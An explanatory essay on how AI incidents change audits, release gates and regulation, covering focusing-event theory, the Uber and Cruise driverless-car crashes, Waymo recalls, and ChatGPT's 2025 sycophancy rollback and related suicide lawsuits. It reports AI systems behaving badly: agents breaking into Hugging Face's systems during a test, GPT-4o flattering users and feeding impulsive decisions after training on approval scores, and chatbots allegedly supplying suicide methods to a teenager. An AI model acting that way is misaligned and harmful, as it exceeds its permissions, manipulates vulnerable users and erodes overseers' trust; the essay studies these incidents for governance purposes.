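# How AI incidents change audits, release practice and the law, and whether the changes last

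## How an accident can change the rules

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system causes harm, or in which the developer loses control of the system. A driverless car injuring a pedestrian is one example. In another, in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. Incidents like these often lead to new rules. The company may test its products differently, outside reviewers may gain access they lacked, or a legislature may pass a law. Political scientists have spent decades studying how rules change after oil spills, earthquakes, plane crashes and nuclear accidents. They have found that the process is more complicated than lawmakers repairing a fault that a disaster has exposed.

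### Incidents, reviews, audits and gates

Suppose a small company sells pharmacies an AI assistant that reads prescriptions and prepares refills. After an update, the assistant starts dropping decimal points. Forty patients in one town receive ten times the dose their doctors ordered, and two go to hospital.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, defines an AI incident as an event, or series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to harm (Perset and Aranda, 2024, *Defining AI incidents and related terms*). The harm may be to people's health, to the running of critical infrastructure, to human rights and other legally protected rights, or to property, communities or the environment. Harm to health includes psychological injury, and use includes misuse.

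Now suppose a pharmacist notices the wrong doses before the bags leave the counter, and nobody gets hurt. Under the OECD's definition this is an AI hazard, an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. Perset and Aranda classify all near misses this way. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) reports that the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, originally defined incidents to include events that very nearly caused harm, so the pharmacist's catch would have qualified. Recent regulation has moved towards narrow categories tied to particular harms. In a regulated market, the definition determines what the company must report and what it may be liable for. Definitions also differ on loss of control that causes no harm. If the assistant begins ordering from a wholesaler it has no permission to use, and staff cancel the orders in time, the event is a hazard under the OECD's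 definition but an incident under the wider usage that includes loss of control.

After the overdoses, someone has to find out what happened and why, through an inquiry called a post-incident review. The company can run the review alone or invite outsiders, or a public body such as a medicines regulator can step in. A regulator may have the power to demand the assistant's logs, while invited outsiders see only what the company agrees to show them.

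An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. For example, someone gives the assistant 10,000 old prescriptions and counts the wrong doses. In a third-party audit, someone from outside the company compares its claims or controls with a stated standard. If the company's written policy promises the 10,000-prescription test before every update, an auditor checks whether staff ran it before that weekend. The assistant could do well on the test and the company could still fail the audit because nobody repeated the test for the latest update. The company could also pass the audit while the assistant got decimal doses wrong, if the company's records were in order and the test prescriptions contained no decimals.

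A release gate is a condition that a model or product must meet before it goes to users. Here, the condition might be that the test finds no wrong doses before an update goes to any pharmacy. How well the gate works depends on who can waive it. If the head of sales can easily do so, it will not stop many unsafe updates.

### Focusing events

Most incidents change nothing outside the company concerned, and many change little inside it. Legislatures will consider few of them. The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 the year before, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*. The OECD's monitor, which works from news reports, listed about 19,660 incidents and hazards in early December 2026. One of the newest was a case of cheating in a South Korean high school exam.

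Political scientists call the exceptions focusing events. John Kingdon coined the term in 1984 and used it loosely for disasters, powerful symbols and politicians' personal experiences. Thomas Birkland tightened it in *After Disaster* (1997), which studies earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents and sets out to explain why only some of them change policy. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) reproduces his definition. A potential focusing event is sudden and relatively rare. It does harm, or reveals possible future harm, to a particular place or community of interest. Policymakers and the public learn of it "virtually simultaneously". Birkland says "potential" because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention an event will draw. He looks for an event's effects over the following two years.

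Forty overdoses in one town on one weekend would be a focusing event, but the same forty scattered across a country over a year and found by a statistician would not, although the harm is identical. Kingdon similarly observed that aviation produces focusing events more readily than road travel, which is more dangerous, because a plane crash kills many people at once. Events that come close together also reinforce one another. In Kingdon's interviews with transport experts, every mention of aviation accidents came after a mid-air collision over San Diego in late 1978 and the crash of a DC-10 in Chicago in 1979.

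Birkland's requirement that policymakers and the public learn of an event at the same time is hard to apply to AI, because the company has the logs and may know about an incident for weeks before anybody else does. DeLeo and colleagues compared COVID-19 with Birkland's definition of a focusing event and found that the pandemic was not sudden for American policymakers, was not confined to one place, and was known to officials before the public took notice. Congress still passed eleven laws in response between March and August 2020, but they dealt with relief, testing and treatment, and none tried to prevent the next pandemic. An event that doesn't meet Birkland's definition can therefore still dominate the agenda, but it may not lead to rules meant to prevent a recurrence.

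### Three streams and a short window

Kingdon's larger theory explains why attention alone achieves little. It describes three mostly independent streams of activity. In the problem stream, conditions compete for the attention of policymakers, who can seriously consider only a few. In the policy stream, researchers, officials, legislative staff and interest groups work on solutions, often for years and with some other problem in mind. The politics stream consists of the national mood, pressure from organised interests, and who holds office. A major change needs all three to meet in what Kingdon called a window of opportunity, and most windows close before anyone uses them.

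In this theory, the remedy is usually developed before the accident. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), in *Multiple streams analysis*, explain that attention moves on faster than anyone can design a workable law. A proposal has to be technically feasible, tolerable in cost, and acceptable to specialists and elected politicians, and it usually takes many rounds of revision to meet these conditions. People who want change, whom Kingdon called policy entrepreneurs, therefore prepare their solutions early and wait for a problem to attach them to. Cairney and Zahariadis add that a problem may hold policymakers' attention only once they know a solution exists.

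In the pharmacy case, a patients' group might have spent six years working on a bill to require outside audits of medical software. On the Monday after the overdoses, it has a draft, a list of sponsors and an example of the harm the bill is meant to prevent. A rival group with a better idea but no draft will probably not get its idea adopted. The company and its allies have an interest in delay. *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (Birkland, 2019) describes the contest as partly one over timing, in which advocates hurry to link their proposal to the event and opponents try to delay action until the debate has moved from alarm to cost.

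Delay works because public alarm fades. In 1972 Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle" of five stages. At first, a bad condition exists but few people notice it. The public then discovers it with alarm and is confident that society can fix it. Next, people realise what a fix would cost and who would pay. Interest declines, and the issue then gets little attention for a long time, with occasional revivals. Downs did not think every issue followed this cycle. Simonpoli (2023), in a study guide to his article, lists the features that make it likely: most people do not suffer from the problem, the arrangements behind it benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and the subject lacks the drama to stay in the news. An AI product that helps millions of people and badly harms a few dozen seems to have at least the first two.

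Downs based his idea on his impression of environmental politics and measured nothing. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, tested it on 2,071 events in which the US federal government created, replaced or abolished an organisation between 1933 and 1982. Activity came in waves, at different times for different subjects, but did not fall back to its starting level. In five areas, including defence, welfare and transport, activity was on average 66 percent higher after the peak decade than before it. Peters and Hogwood attribute this to the agencies that a burst of interest leaves behind, which still have staff, budgets and clients after the public loses interest. The measure is crude, since a government can reshuffle its offices without altering any policy, and housing, which also peaked in the 1940s, shows no such rise in their table. Still, the results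 suggest that a reform's survival depends heavily on whether it has an organisation behind it by the time people notice what it costs.

OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorted news reports into fourteen themes and found that some had a growing share of coverage, some came and went, and some were declining.

### The attribution problem

If advocates draft their solutions in advance, an accident may contribute less to the law that follows it than it appears to. Parliament might pass the patients' group's bill a year after the overdoses, and newspapers might call it the pharmacy law. The overdoses may have changed the bill's content, for instance by leading to a clause nobody had thought of before, on retesting after updates. They may have won the votes needed to pass a bill stuck in committee. They may only have sped up a bill that already had a majority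 and would have passed the following spring. Or they may have made no difference, because the government was going to act anyway.

Most real cases are mixed. DeLeo and colleagues credit the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill off Alaska with ending a long deadlock in Congress and bringing about the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. A deadlock implies that people were already arguing over proposals, so the spill explains why the act passed better than it explains every clause. The USA Patriot Act, which widened American police and intelligence powers after the attacks of September 11, 2001, is a clearer example of an event helping existing proposals become law. Birkland notes that the political right had wanted many, if not most, of its provisions for years. Even in aviation security, where the attacks exposed a specific weakness, specialists already knew about most of the measures that Congress took up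 and about the danger of someone rushing the cockpit.

The link between event and outcome is weakest for Three Mile Island, the American reactor accident of 1979. Birkland cites earlier research by Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, who concluded that the civilian nuclear option was effectively dead by 1974, although many people believe that the accident killed the nuclear industry in the United States. Birkland concludes more generally that focusing events can break deadlocks or speed up existing trends but "do not by themselves create new politics and policies".

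Several kinds of evidence help to tell these possibilities apart. Comparing the final text with the last draft from before the accident shows how the content changed. A clause that appears only in the later text, and that addresses a finding of the post-incident review, probably came from the accident. To judge whether the accident changed votes, one needs to know whether the bill had failed before, by how much, which members changed sides and what reasons they gave. On timing, a consultation already under way when the accident happened, or a deadline already in law, suggests that the change was coming anyway. If a neighbouring country with no overdoses passed the same audit rule in the same year, the overdoses look less important, unless the neighbour was also reacting to them.

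Companies are harder to study than legislatures because they keep most of their drafts private. The best evidence is often a dated public commitment, or a competitor that made the same change without having an accident.

An accident may have been decisive even if the law that followed it was drafted years earlier. On Kingdon's account, such a draft should nearly always exist. If a bill fails for ten years and then passes three months after a disaster, that is strong evidence that the disaster mattered, even if the bill's text has not changed.

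### Whether it is wise to legislate after an accident

The argument in favour is that an accident provides both evidence and political will. Before the overdoses, a regulator who worried about decimal points was speculating, and the company could say so. Afterwards, the regulator could point to logs, patients and a review. Political support for new rules also grows after an accident. Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, found that most of the events he examined changed the dominant issues in their field, and that interest groups often mobilised around them. A legislature that doesn't act soon after an accident may wait a long time for another chance.

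The part of this argument about evidence is weaker than it sounds. Birkland himself came to doubt that accidents add much information in fields where they happen regularly, since specialists usually know the weaknesses already but have lacked an audience. A new law doesn't prove that anyone has learned anything either. DeLeo and colleagues point out that many laws just give existing programmes more money, without any assessment of whether those programmes work.

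The usual objection is that lawmakers act too hastily after a disaster, and the response to September 11 supports it. Congress passed the Patriot Act within weeks. The commission of inquiry began more than a year after the attacks and reported in 2004, when the Department of Homeland Security was already open. Lawmakers also choose measures they can pass. After the Columbine school shooting of 1999, Americans blamed guns, video games, parents and school funding, among other things. Birkland found that the resulting federal laws concentrated on harsher penalties and money for school security and violence prevention, because those were within Congress's power.

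Rules written after an accident also tend to address the failure that just happened. A law that makes every pharmacy assistant double-check decimal points would have prevented the forty overdoses, but it would not help if next year's model confuses two patients with the same surname. A requirement to test each update for a wide range of errors would cover both errors, but it is harder to write and to explain to a parliament that has just heard from the families.

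Much of this disagreement is about timing. If interest lasts about two years and a thorough inquiry takes three, a legislature that waits for the facts may no longer have the votes to act, while one that acts at once may get the facts wrong. Hasty first attempts can be corrected, however. Peters and Hogwood found that bursts of new federal organisations tended to be followed by periods of replacement. In commerce, replacements of existing bodies made up 38 percent of the changes in the 1930s and 76 percent in the 1940s. This gives some support to acting early, provided the issue still has attention when the first attempt needs correcting.

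### Five questions for any case

An accident's effect on the rules is easier to judge with the same five questions each time.

1. What was the rule before? If the pharmacy company's policy already required a test before every update, then a "new" testing rule may be the old one with a new date on it.
2. What changed? A promise, a published policy, a working release gate and a statute are different things, and the announcement may not make clear which one is on offer.
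3. Was the change already under way? Earlier drafts, failed votes and existing deadlines are the places to look.
4. Who checks compliance? It may be the company's own staff, an auditor whom the company pays, or a regulator with the power to demand records. It may also be nobody.
5. Does the change still hold? Durability is the degree to which a reform remains in force, funded and enforced years after the incident. Its opposite is rollback, the later weakening, narrowing or repeal of a reform. Rollback need not involve a vote: an audit law can stay on the books long after the government has stopped paying the people who read the audits.

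## Driverless cars: the Uber and Cruise crashes

Two crashes involving driverless cars happened long enough ago that all five questions can be answered. In March 2018 a test car run by the ride-hailing company Uber killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. In October 2023 a car run by Cruise, which was mostly owned by General Motors (GM), dragged a pedestrian along a street in San Francisco. Uber responded mainly by changing its software and its supervision of test drivers. Cruise got into more trouble over what it told regulators than over the crash.

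American law divides the regulation of cars between the federal government and the states. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets safety standards for vehicles and acts on defects, while the states license drivers and regulate how people use vehicles on their roads. A self-driving car is both vehicle and driver, and in 2018 neither level of government had taken full responsibility for checking such cars.

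### Tempe, March 2018

A modified Volvo driven by Uber's software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, at 9:58 on a Sunday night as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. The car was traveling at 39 miles per hour. An Uber employee sat behind the wheel, with instructions to take over in an emergency.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigated the Uber crash. It determines the probable cause of transport accidents and recommends changes, but it cannot fine a company, withdraw a permit or order a recall. Its regulations describe its investigations as fact-finding with "no adverse parties", and federal law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages over the accident. These limits give a company less reason to withhold information. Uber gave the investigators a comprehensive record of the trip and played back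 the sensor data for them. The limits also mean the board has to persuade others to act on its findings. Some researchers want a similar board for AI.

The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) includes a timeline of the last seconds before the crash, taken from the car's data. The radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet away.

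| Seconds before impact | Software's classification of Herzberg | Software's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Moving along the next lane and standing still by turns |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
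| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

As Herzberg walked across the road, the software kept changing its classification of her. Each time, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object with no history of movement. The software could predict that somebody would cross outside a crosswalk only if it had continuously classified that person as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one.

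The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but did not brake immediately. Uber's engineers had worried that the car would brake violently for hazards that weren't there, so they had programmed a one-second delay. This gave the software time to check the hazard and the driver time to take over, but no alarm told the driver when the delay began. After the delay, the car would brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alarm and slow gently, even though hard braking would have softened the impact. Uber also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking while its software was driving, because it was concerned about radar interference.

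This design made the driver the main safeguard, but her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked up about a second before impact. In a police test under the same lighting, an officer in the car could see a person at the roadside from 637 feet away. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity, and named her inattention as the probable cause.

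It also blamed Uber's "inadequate safety culture". The division that ran the tests had more than 1,000 staff and no safety department. In autumn 2017 it had cut the crew of each car from two people to one, which let it put more cars on the road. Cameras filmed the drivers, but managers seldom watched the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 drivers using phones against the rules and dismissed nine of them. The investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed video of the driver in the Tempe crash.

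### What changed after Tempe

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash. A week later, Arizona's governor suspended the company's permission to test in the state. Uber conducted its own review and commissioned an outside one, and resumed testing in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 miles per hour.

By then the software kept an object's history when its classification changed, allowed for pedestrians crossing mid-block, and no longer delayed emergency braking. The Volvo's own safety systems stayed on. Each car carried two people again, and a chime sounded if a camera detected the driver looking away for several seconds. A new safety department, independent of the engineers developing the software, took over training and operational safety, and any employee could ask for testing to stop.

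Uber simulated the Tempe crash with newer software and reported that the car would have begun braking more than four seconds before the original impact. The company ran this test itself, on the crash its engineers had most reason to prepare for. The second crew member and the independent safety department are better evidence of reform, because they guard against failures nobody has seen yet. Uber expected a full safety management system to take four to five years. It sold the division to Aurora, another self-driving vehicle developer, in December 2020, before that time was up.

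Governments did less. Arizona did not change its testing rules, and in late 2019 other companies could still test there just as Uber had. Pennsylvania published testing guidance in July 2018. A state task force had existed since 2016, so guidance may well have been coming anyway, but its members told the NTSB that the crash had significantly influenced the content. Under the guidance, cars going faster than 25 miles per hour should have either a second person inside or a lone driver with extra training. Companies did not have to apply for a permit, though all six testing in the state had done so. California had required permits since 2014 and extended its rules to cars without a driver in April 2018, probably too soon after the Tempe crash to be a response to it.

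Companies could send NHTSA a voluntary report on the safety of their testing. The NTSB asked the agency to make these reports compulsory and to evaluate them. Only 16 companies had submitted one, while 62 held California testing permits. NHTSA (2020) replied to the recommendations in March 2020, but the next major federal requirement dealt with crashes after they happened.

### The crash-reporting order

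In June 2021 NHTSA issued Standing General Order 2021-01. According to CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Orders Crash Reporting for ADAS and Automated Driving System Equipped Vehicles* (2021), the order applies to automated driving systems, which do all the driving in at least some conditions, and to "Level 2" driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a human watches the road.

Manufacturers of both kinds, and operators of automated driving systems, have to report certain crashes if the technology was on at any point in the 30 seconds beforehand. Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements for Automated Driving* lists deaths, injuries that send someone to hospital, and crashes involving a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user among the triggers. Under the original order, companies had to report the most serious crashes within a day of learning about them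 and send an update after ten days. An amendment gave them five days to report less serious crashes from May 2023 (Walters and Watkins, 2023, *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes*).

Under the amendment, each report had to include a written description of events before, during and after the crash. Five months after it took effect, Cruise submitted a report that omitted the events after the crash.

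### San Francisco, October 2023

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman who was crossing a San Francisco street against the light. The impact threw her into the path of a Cruise car with nobody inside, and the Nissan driver fled. The Cruise car braked, ran over her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, after which the car was programmed to pull out of traffic. It did not detect the woman underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

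GM and Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out what Cruise had told the authorities. Cruise (2024) filed the firm's report with a state regulator the following January, so the sequence of events is unusually well documented.

An engineer posted a message about the dragging at 3:45 the next morning. At least 109 employees attended two meetings early that morning where it was discussed. Staff could watch the full 45-second video from 6:28. But senior managers were preoccupied with early news reports that had blamed Cruise's car for the first collision and left out the Nissan. Reporters received a clip that stopped just before Cruise's car hit the woman.

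Cruise briefed the mayor's office at 10:05, NHTSA at 10:30 and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, at 11:30. Notes from a preparatory meeting described the dragging as "the biggest issue", but Cruise planned to play the full video and wait for questions. In all three briefings a poor internet connection disrupted the video, nobody asked about the dragging, and nobody from Cruise mentioned it. At 3:30 that afternoon the video played properly for the city's transport, police and fire officials, who asked about the dragging.

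Cruise sent the full video to NHTSA that day but to the DMV only ten days later. Its one-day report to NHTSA omitted the dragging. A paralegal filed the ten-day report without a lawyer's review, stating that there were "no updates related to this incident". Cruise described the dragging in a recall notice to NHTSA on 2 November and, under pressure from GM, in its 30-day crash report the next day.

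By then the DMV had heard about the dragging from another government agency. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permit to operate without drivers, citing the omission among its reasons. Cruise stopped driverless service in every city two days later. It then recalled all 950 of its automated driving systems to correct the software, and in December it laid off about a quarter of its staff.

### Two accounts of Cruise's intentions

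Quinn Emanuel reviewed more than 205,000 documents, interviewed 88 people and published its report in January 2024. The firm blamed poor leadership, weak coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. It concluded that the evidence did not show employees had intended to mislead anyone, noting that Cruise had sent NHTSA the full video within hours.

Welch (2024), in *GM admits to 'numerous' failings in Cruise robotaxi debacle*, reported that GM accepted the criticism and hoped the admission would help get its cars back on the road. The review was limited because the lawyers worked for the companies they were investigating, interviewed no regulators and did not assess whether the cars were safe.

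Ten months later, federal prosecutors announced a different conclusion. In *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California said that Cruise had accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. Cruise agreed to a $500,000 fine and a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, under which the government does not pursue the charge while the company meets its terms. A negotiated admission is weaker evidence than a verdict, because a company may have commercial reasons to settle, but this one shows the risk of treating a commissioned review as conclusive. The review was still useful to both sides, and prosecutors listed Cruise's decision to investigate itself and publish the findings among their reasons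 for agreeing to the deal.

### What the omission cost

The government's fines were small. NHTSA had imposed a $1.5 million penalty in September 2024 for incomplete crash reports, along with at least two years of closer supervision. Cruise had to report its mileage, traffic violations and major software updates, and meet the agency every quarter. The California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses paid passenger services, accused Cruise of withholding information for 15 days. Cruise offered $75,000 in January 2024, and the commission settled for $112,500 that June. The three penalties came to about $2.1 million, all for what Cruise had reported or failed to report, not for hitting or dragging the woman.

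The suspension did much more damage, because it closed Cruise's main market and led to the national halt. GM had invested more than $10 billion in the robotaxi business, but in December 2024 it stopped funding it and moved the technical work into driver assistance for ordinary cars. GM cited the time and money needed to expand, and growing competition. Those reasons are plausible because robotaxis were expensive and Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, was ahead. But Cruise had also lost more than a year of driverless service to the suspension and the halt.

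The DMV might have suspended Cruise's permit even after a completely honest briefing, because a car that drives off with a person trapped underneath has a serious defect. But Cruise had a reasonable defence on the crash itself, since the police considered the Nissan's driver most at fault and Cruise developed a software fix within weeks. The omission gave regulators a reason to doubt everything else the company told them, and a software fix could not restore their trust.

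GM's exit also meant that the reforms had little left to apply to. NHTSA's supervision had a base term of two years, and when that ended in 2026, Cruise had not run a robotaxi service for well over a year. Uber had similarly sold the division it was reforming. Promises and orders that bind one company can end when the business does, so rules that apply to every operator are likely to last longer.

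### The rules in late 2026

The federal reporting order survived in a looser form. NHTSA amended it in April 2025, effective that June, as part of a new policy that aimed partly to speed up the development of automated vehicles in the United States, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*, by the law firm Sidley, notes earlier speculation that the government would repeal the order, and concludes that its basic structure survived while some duties became much lighter. Companies now had five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes. They no longer had to report a crash involving driver assistance merely because the car was towed.

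The Cruise case gives only limited support to critics of the longer deadline. Cruise knew about the dragging within hours and filed on time, but left it out of the report. NHTSA discovered the omission by watching video it had requested, so its power to demand evidence mattered more than the deadline. Dropping whole categories of crash is a greater loss, because the agency may never learn of those crashes. NHTSA also acknowledges that companies have sometimes reported driver assistance as automated driving, and vice versa, which makes the data less reliable.

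The order's legal basis is also temporary. NHTSA had planned to turn the order into a permanent regulation, but in May 2026 the reporting duties still depended on it. In a notice published that month, *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, NHTSA asked for three more years of approval to collect the reports. The agency described this as a reinstatement, the term for a collection whose approval has lapsed. Federal law generally protects people from penalties for ignoring a request for information that lacks current approval. In *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, Consumer Reports called mandatory reporting essential to the agency's work.

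In California, by contrast, the DMV finalised rules on 28 April 2026 that demand more of companies on permits, reporting and the "safety case", a structured argument that a vehicle is safe enough to operate, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). The Public Utilities Commission's separate requirements for robotaxis did not change. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* lists wider collision reporting and a power to limit a company's fleet size, locations, speed or operating weather. ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations; autonomous trucks get testing green light* reported that police can now cite driverless cars for traffic violations and that companies must answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds.

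Some of these provisions reflect the lessons of the Cruise case, though the crash may not have prompted them. The same rules opened the state's roads to driverless trucks weighing over 10,000 pounds, a change the freight industry wanted.

### Whether trust returned

When Cruise halted its driverless cars in October 2023, it told NHTSA that it wanted to rebuild public trust. Cruise never resumed a driverless service, so Waymo is a better test of whether the industry rebuilt that trust.

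Waymo publishes its crash rates per mile and compares them with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. This is more than the law requires, and outsiders can check some of the data against the crash reports Waymo files with NHTSA. But crash rates do not cover dangerous driving that has not yet hurt anyone, which the OECD would class as a hazard. Regulators' main disputes with Waymo in late 2026 were about this kind of driving.

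NHTSA began investigating Waymo in October 2025 after video from Atlanta showed one of its cars going around a school bus that had stopped with its lights flashing. Waymo finished updating its software on 17 November and filed a recall in December. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles to check whether the fix had worked. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), which quotes the agency's filing, reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after the update. Waymo responded that it had received no citations since March. The inquiry had not reached a finding, but the agency evidently did not accept a completed recall as proof that the problem was fixed.

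California acted faster, barring Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November. The DMV called the company's freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety". Paoletto (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that three Waymo cars had entered a closed construction zone on Highway 101. On another freeway, a driver had filmed a Waymo car trying to pass police officers who were slowing traffic. Waymo emphasised that there had been no injuries or collisions at the construction site. It also suspended freeway trips in its other markets, where the order did not apply. Potter reported in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo had already halted freeway rides in California once that year.

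The DMV treated Waymo more gently than Cruise, letting Waymo keep its permit and continue driving on city streets. Better disclosure may be part of the reason. But Waymo's cars had not injured anyone in these incidents, and the April rules expressly allow such partial restrictions, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of disclosure.

By late 2026, Waymo had not earned enough trust for regulators to accept its assurances. KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* reported that the freeway restriction will last until Waymo corrects the problems. On 30 November, Waymo issued two recalls of its entire fleet of 4,488 cars, one because the cars entered closed freeway lanes and the other because they failed to stay stopped when police signalled by hand (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

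## ChatGPT: the 2025 rollback and the suicide lawsuits

California could take Cruise's driverless cars off the road because Cruise needed a permit to run them. OpenAI needs no permit to change ChatGPT, so in 2025 only the company's own checks determined whether a new version was released. A faulty update passed those checks in April. OpenAI withdrew it within days and promised stricter checks. That August, the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT sued the company. Many more lawsuits followed, and legislators took up the issue.

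### How the April update got through

On Friday 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of the company's two post-mortems, gives ChatGPT's weekly users at the time as about 500 million. By Sunday OpenAI knew it had a problem, and that night it changed the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

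The second post-mortem, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the cause. In one stage of training, the model writes answers, a scoring system scores them, and high-scoring answers become more likely. The April update added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this score and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting flattery.

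Before the launch, OpenAI ran the model on prepared sets of questions, and the results generally looked good. It then ran an A/B test, giving a small share of users the new version and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's own expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and did not explicitly name sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, but the release process did not test for it.

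OpenAI therefore had to decide whether to trust good test results or a few testers' unease. It launched the model, and later called this "the wrong call". The results were weaker evidence than they looked because the A/B test, like the training, relied on whether users liked an answer when they saw it. A model trained to earn approval would do well on such a test, and only the testers were judging it by a different standard.

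The tests that could block a launch also dealt mostly with a different danger, malicious users seeking help to do harm. OpenAI checked answers to questions about suicide and health, but it used its tests for deception and invented facts more to track progress than to stop a release.

### What OpenAI promised

The software developer Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, had found the first post-mortem "relatively thin". He compared the second to a good engineering report on a system outage. It committed OpenAI to several changes:

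- It would treat deception, invented facts, unreliability and personality problems as grounds to block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' judgement and the A/B test looked good.
- It would add tests for sycophancy to the release process and improve its other tests of behaviour.
- It would give hands-on testing more weight and, in some cases, let volunteers try a version before launch.
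- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

The first promise directly addressed the April mistake. But OpenAI did not say what result would stop a launch or who would decide, and it did not appoint an outsider to check. The next time testers had a bad feeling about a popular model, OpenAI itself would still weigh their concern against the same commercial incentives.

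### Adam Raine and the earlier Character.AI cases

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old high school student in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025, two weeks before the flattering update, so the update cannot have contributed to his death. The rollback fixed a different problem and returned users to an earlier version of the model he had been using.

His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 26 August. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) lists claims for wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability, which can make a company liable for a defective product even if it was careful. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT gave Adam information about suicide methods and discouraged him from confiding in his family. It also alleges that OpenAI's monitoring software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, yet the conversations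 continued. According to the Raines, OpenAI already blocked requests for copyrighted material but chose not to block conversations about self-harm. If they prove this, OpenAI will find it hard to argue that it lacked the technology to block those conversations.

In a blog post the same day, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards worked best in short exchanges and could become less reliable as a conversation grew longer. A release test that used only single questions would miss that weakness, just as the April tests had missed sycophancy.

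Similar cases had already involved Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after long conversations with one of these characters, and his mother, Megan Garcia, sued that October. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports that Juliana, a girl in Colorado, started using chatbots at 13 and died by suicide within a year. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation's *Victory! The GUARD Act Advances Out of Committee* says that her conversations with Character.AI's characters became extremely sexual.

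In January 2026 Character.AI agreed to settle with several families, including Garcia's. Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology and hired its founders, joined the settlement. The agreement meant that no jury would decide whether the chatbots had caused the deaths.

### What the companies changed

| Date | Company | Change |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Character.AI | Introduced a more restricted model for users under 18 |
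| September 2025 | OpenAI | Launched parental controls, including quiet hours and alerts if a linked teenager shows signs of acute distress |
| November 2025 | Character.AI | Ended open-ended conversations for users under 18 |
| January 2026 | OpenAI | Began rolling out age prediction, which applies teenage safeguards to accounts that seem to belong to minors |
| February 2026 | OpenAI | Retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT |

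OpenAI had begun some of its safety work before the Raines sued. In early August 2025, it said that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognise delusion or emotional dependency, and it added reminders to take a break. But it promised parental controls on the day of the lawsuit and released them about five weeks later. The lawsuit probably affected the timing of OpenAI's changes more than their general direction.

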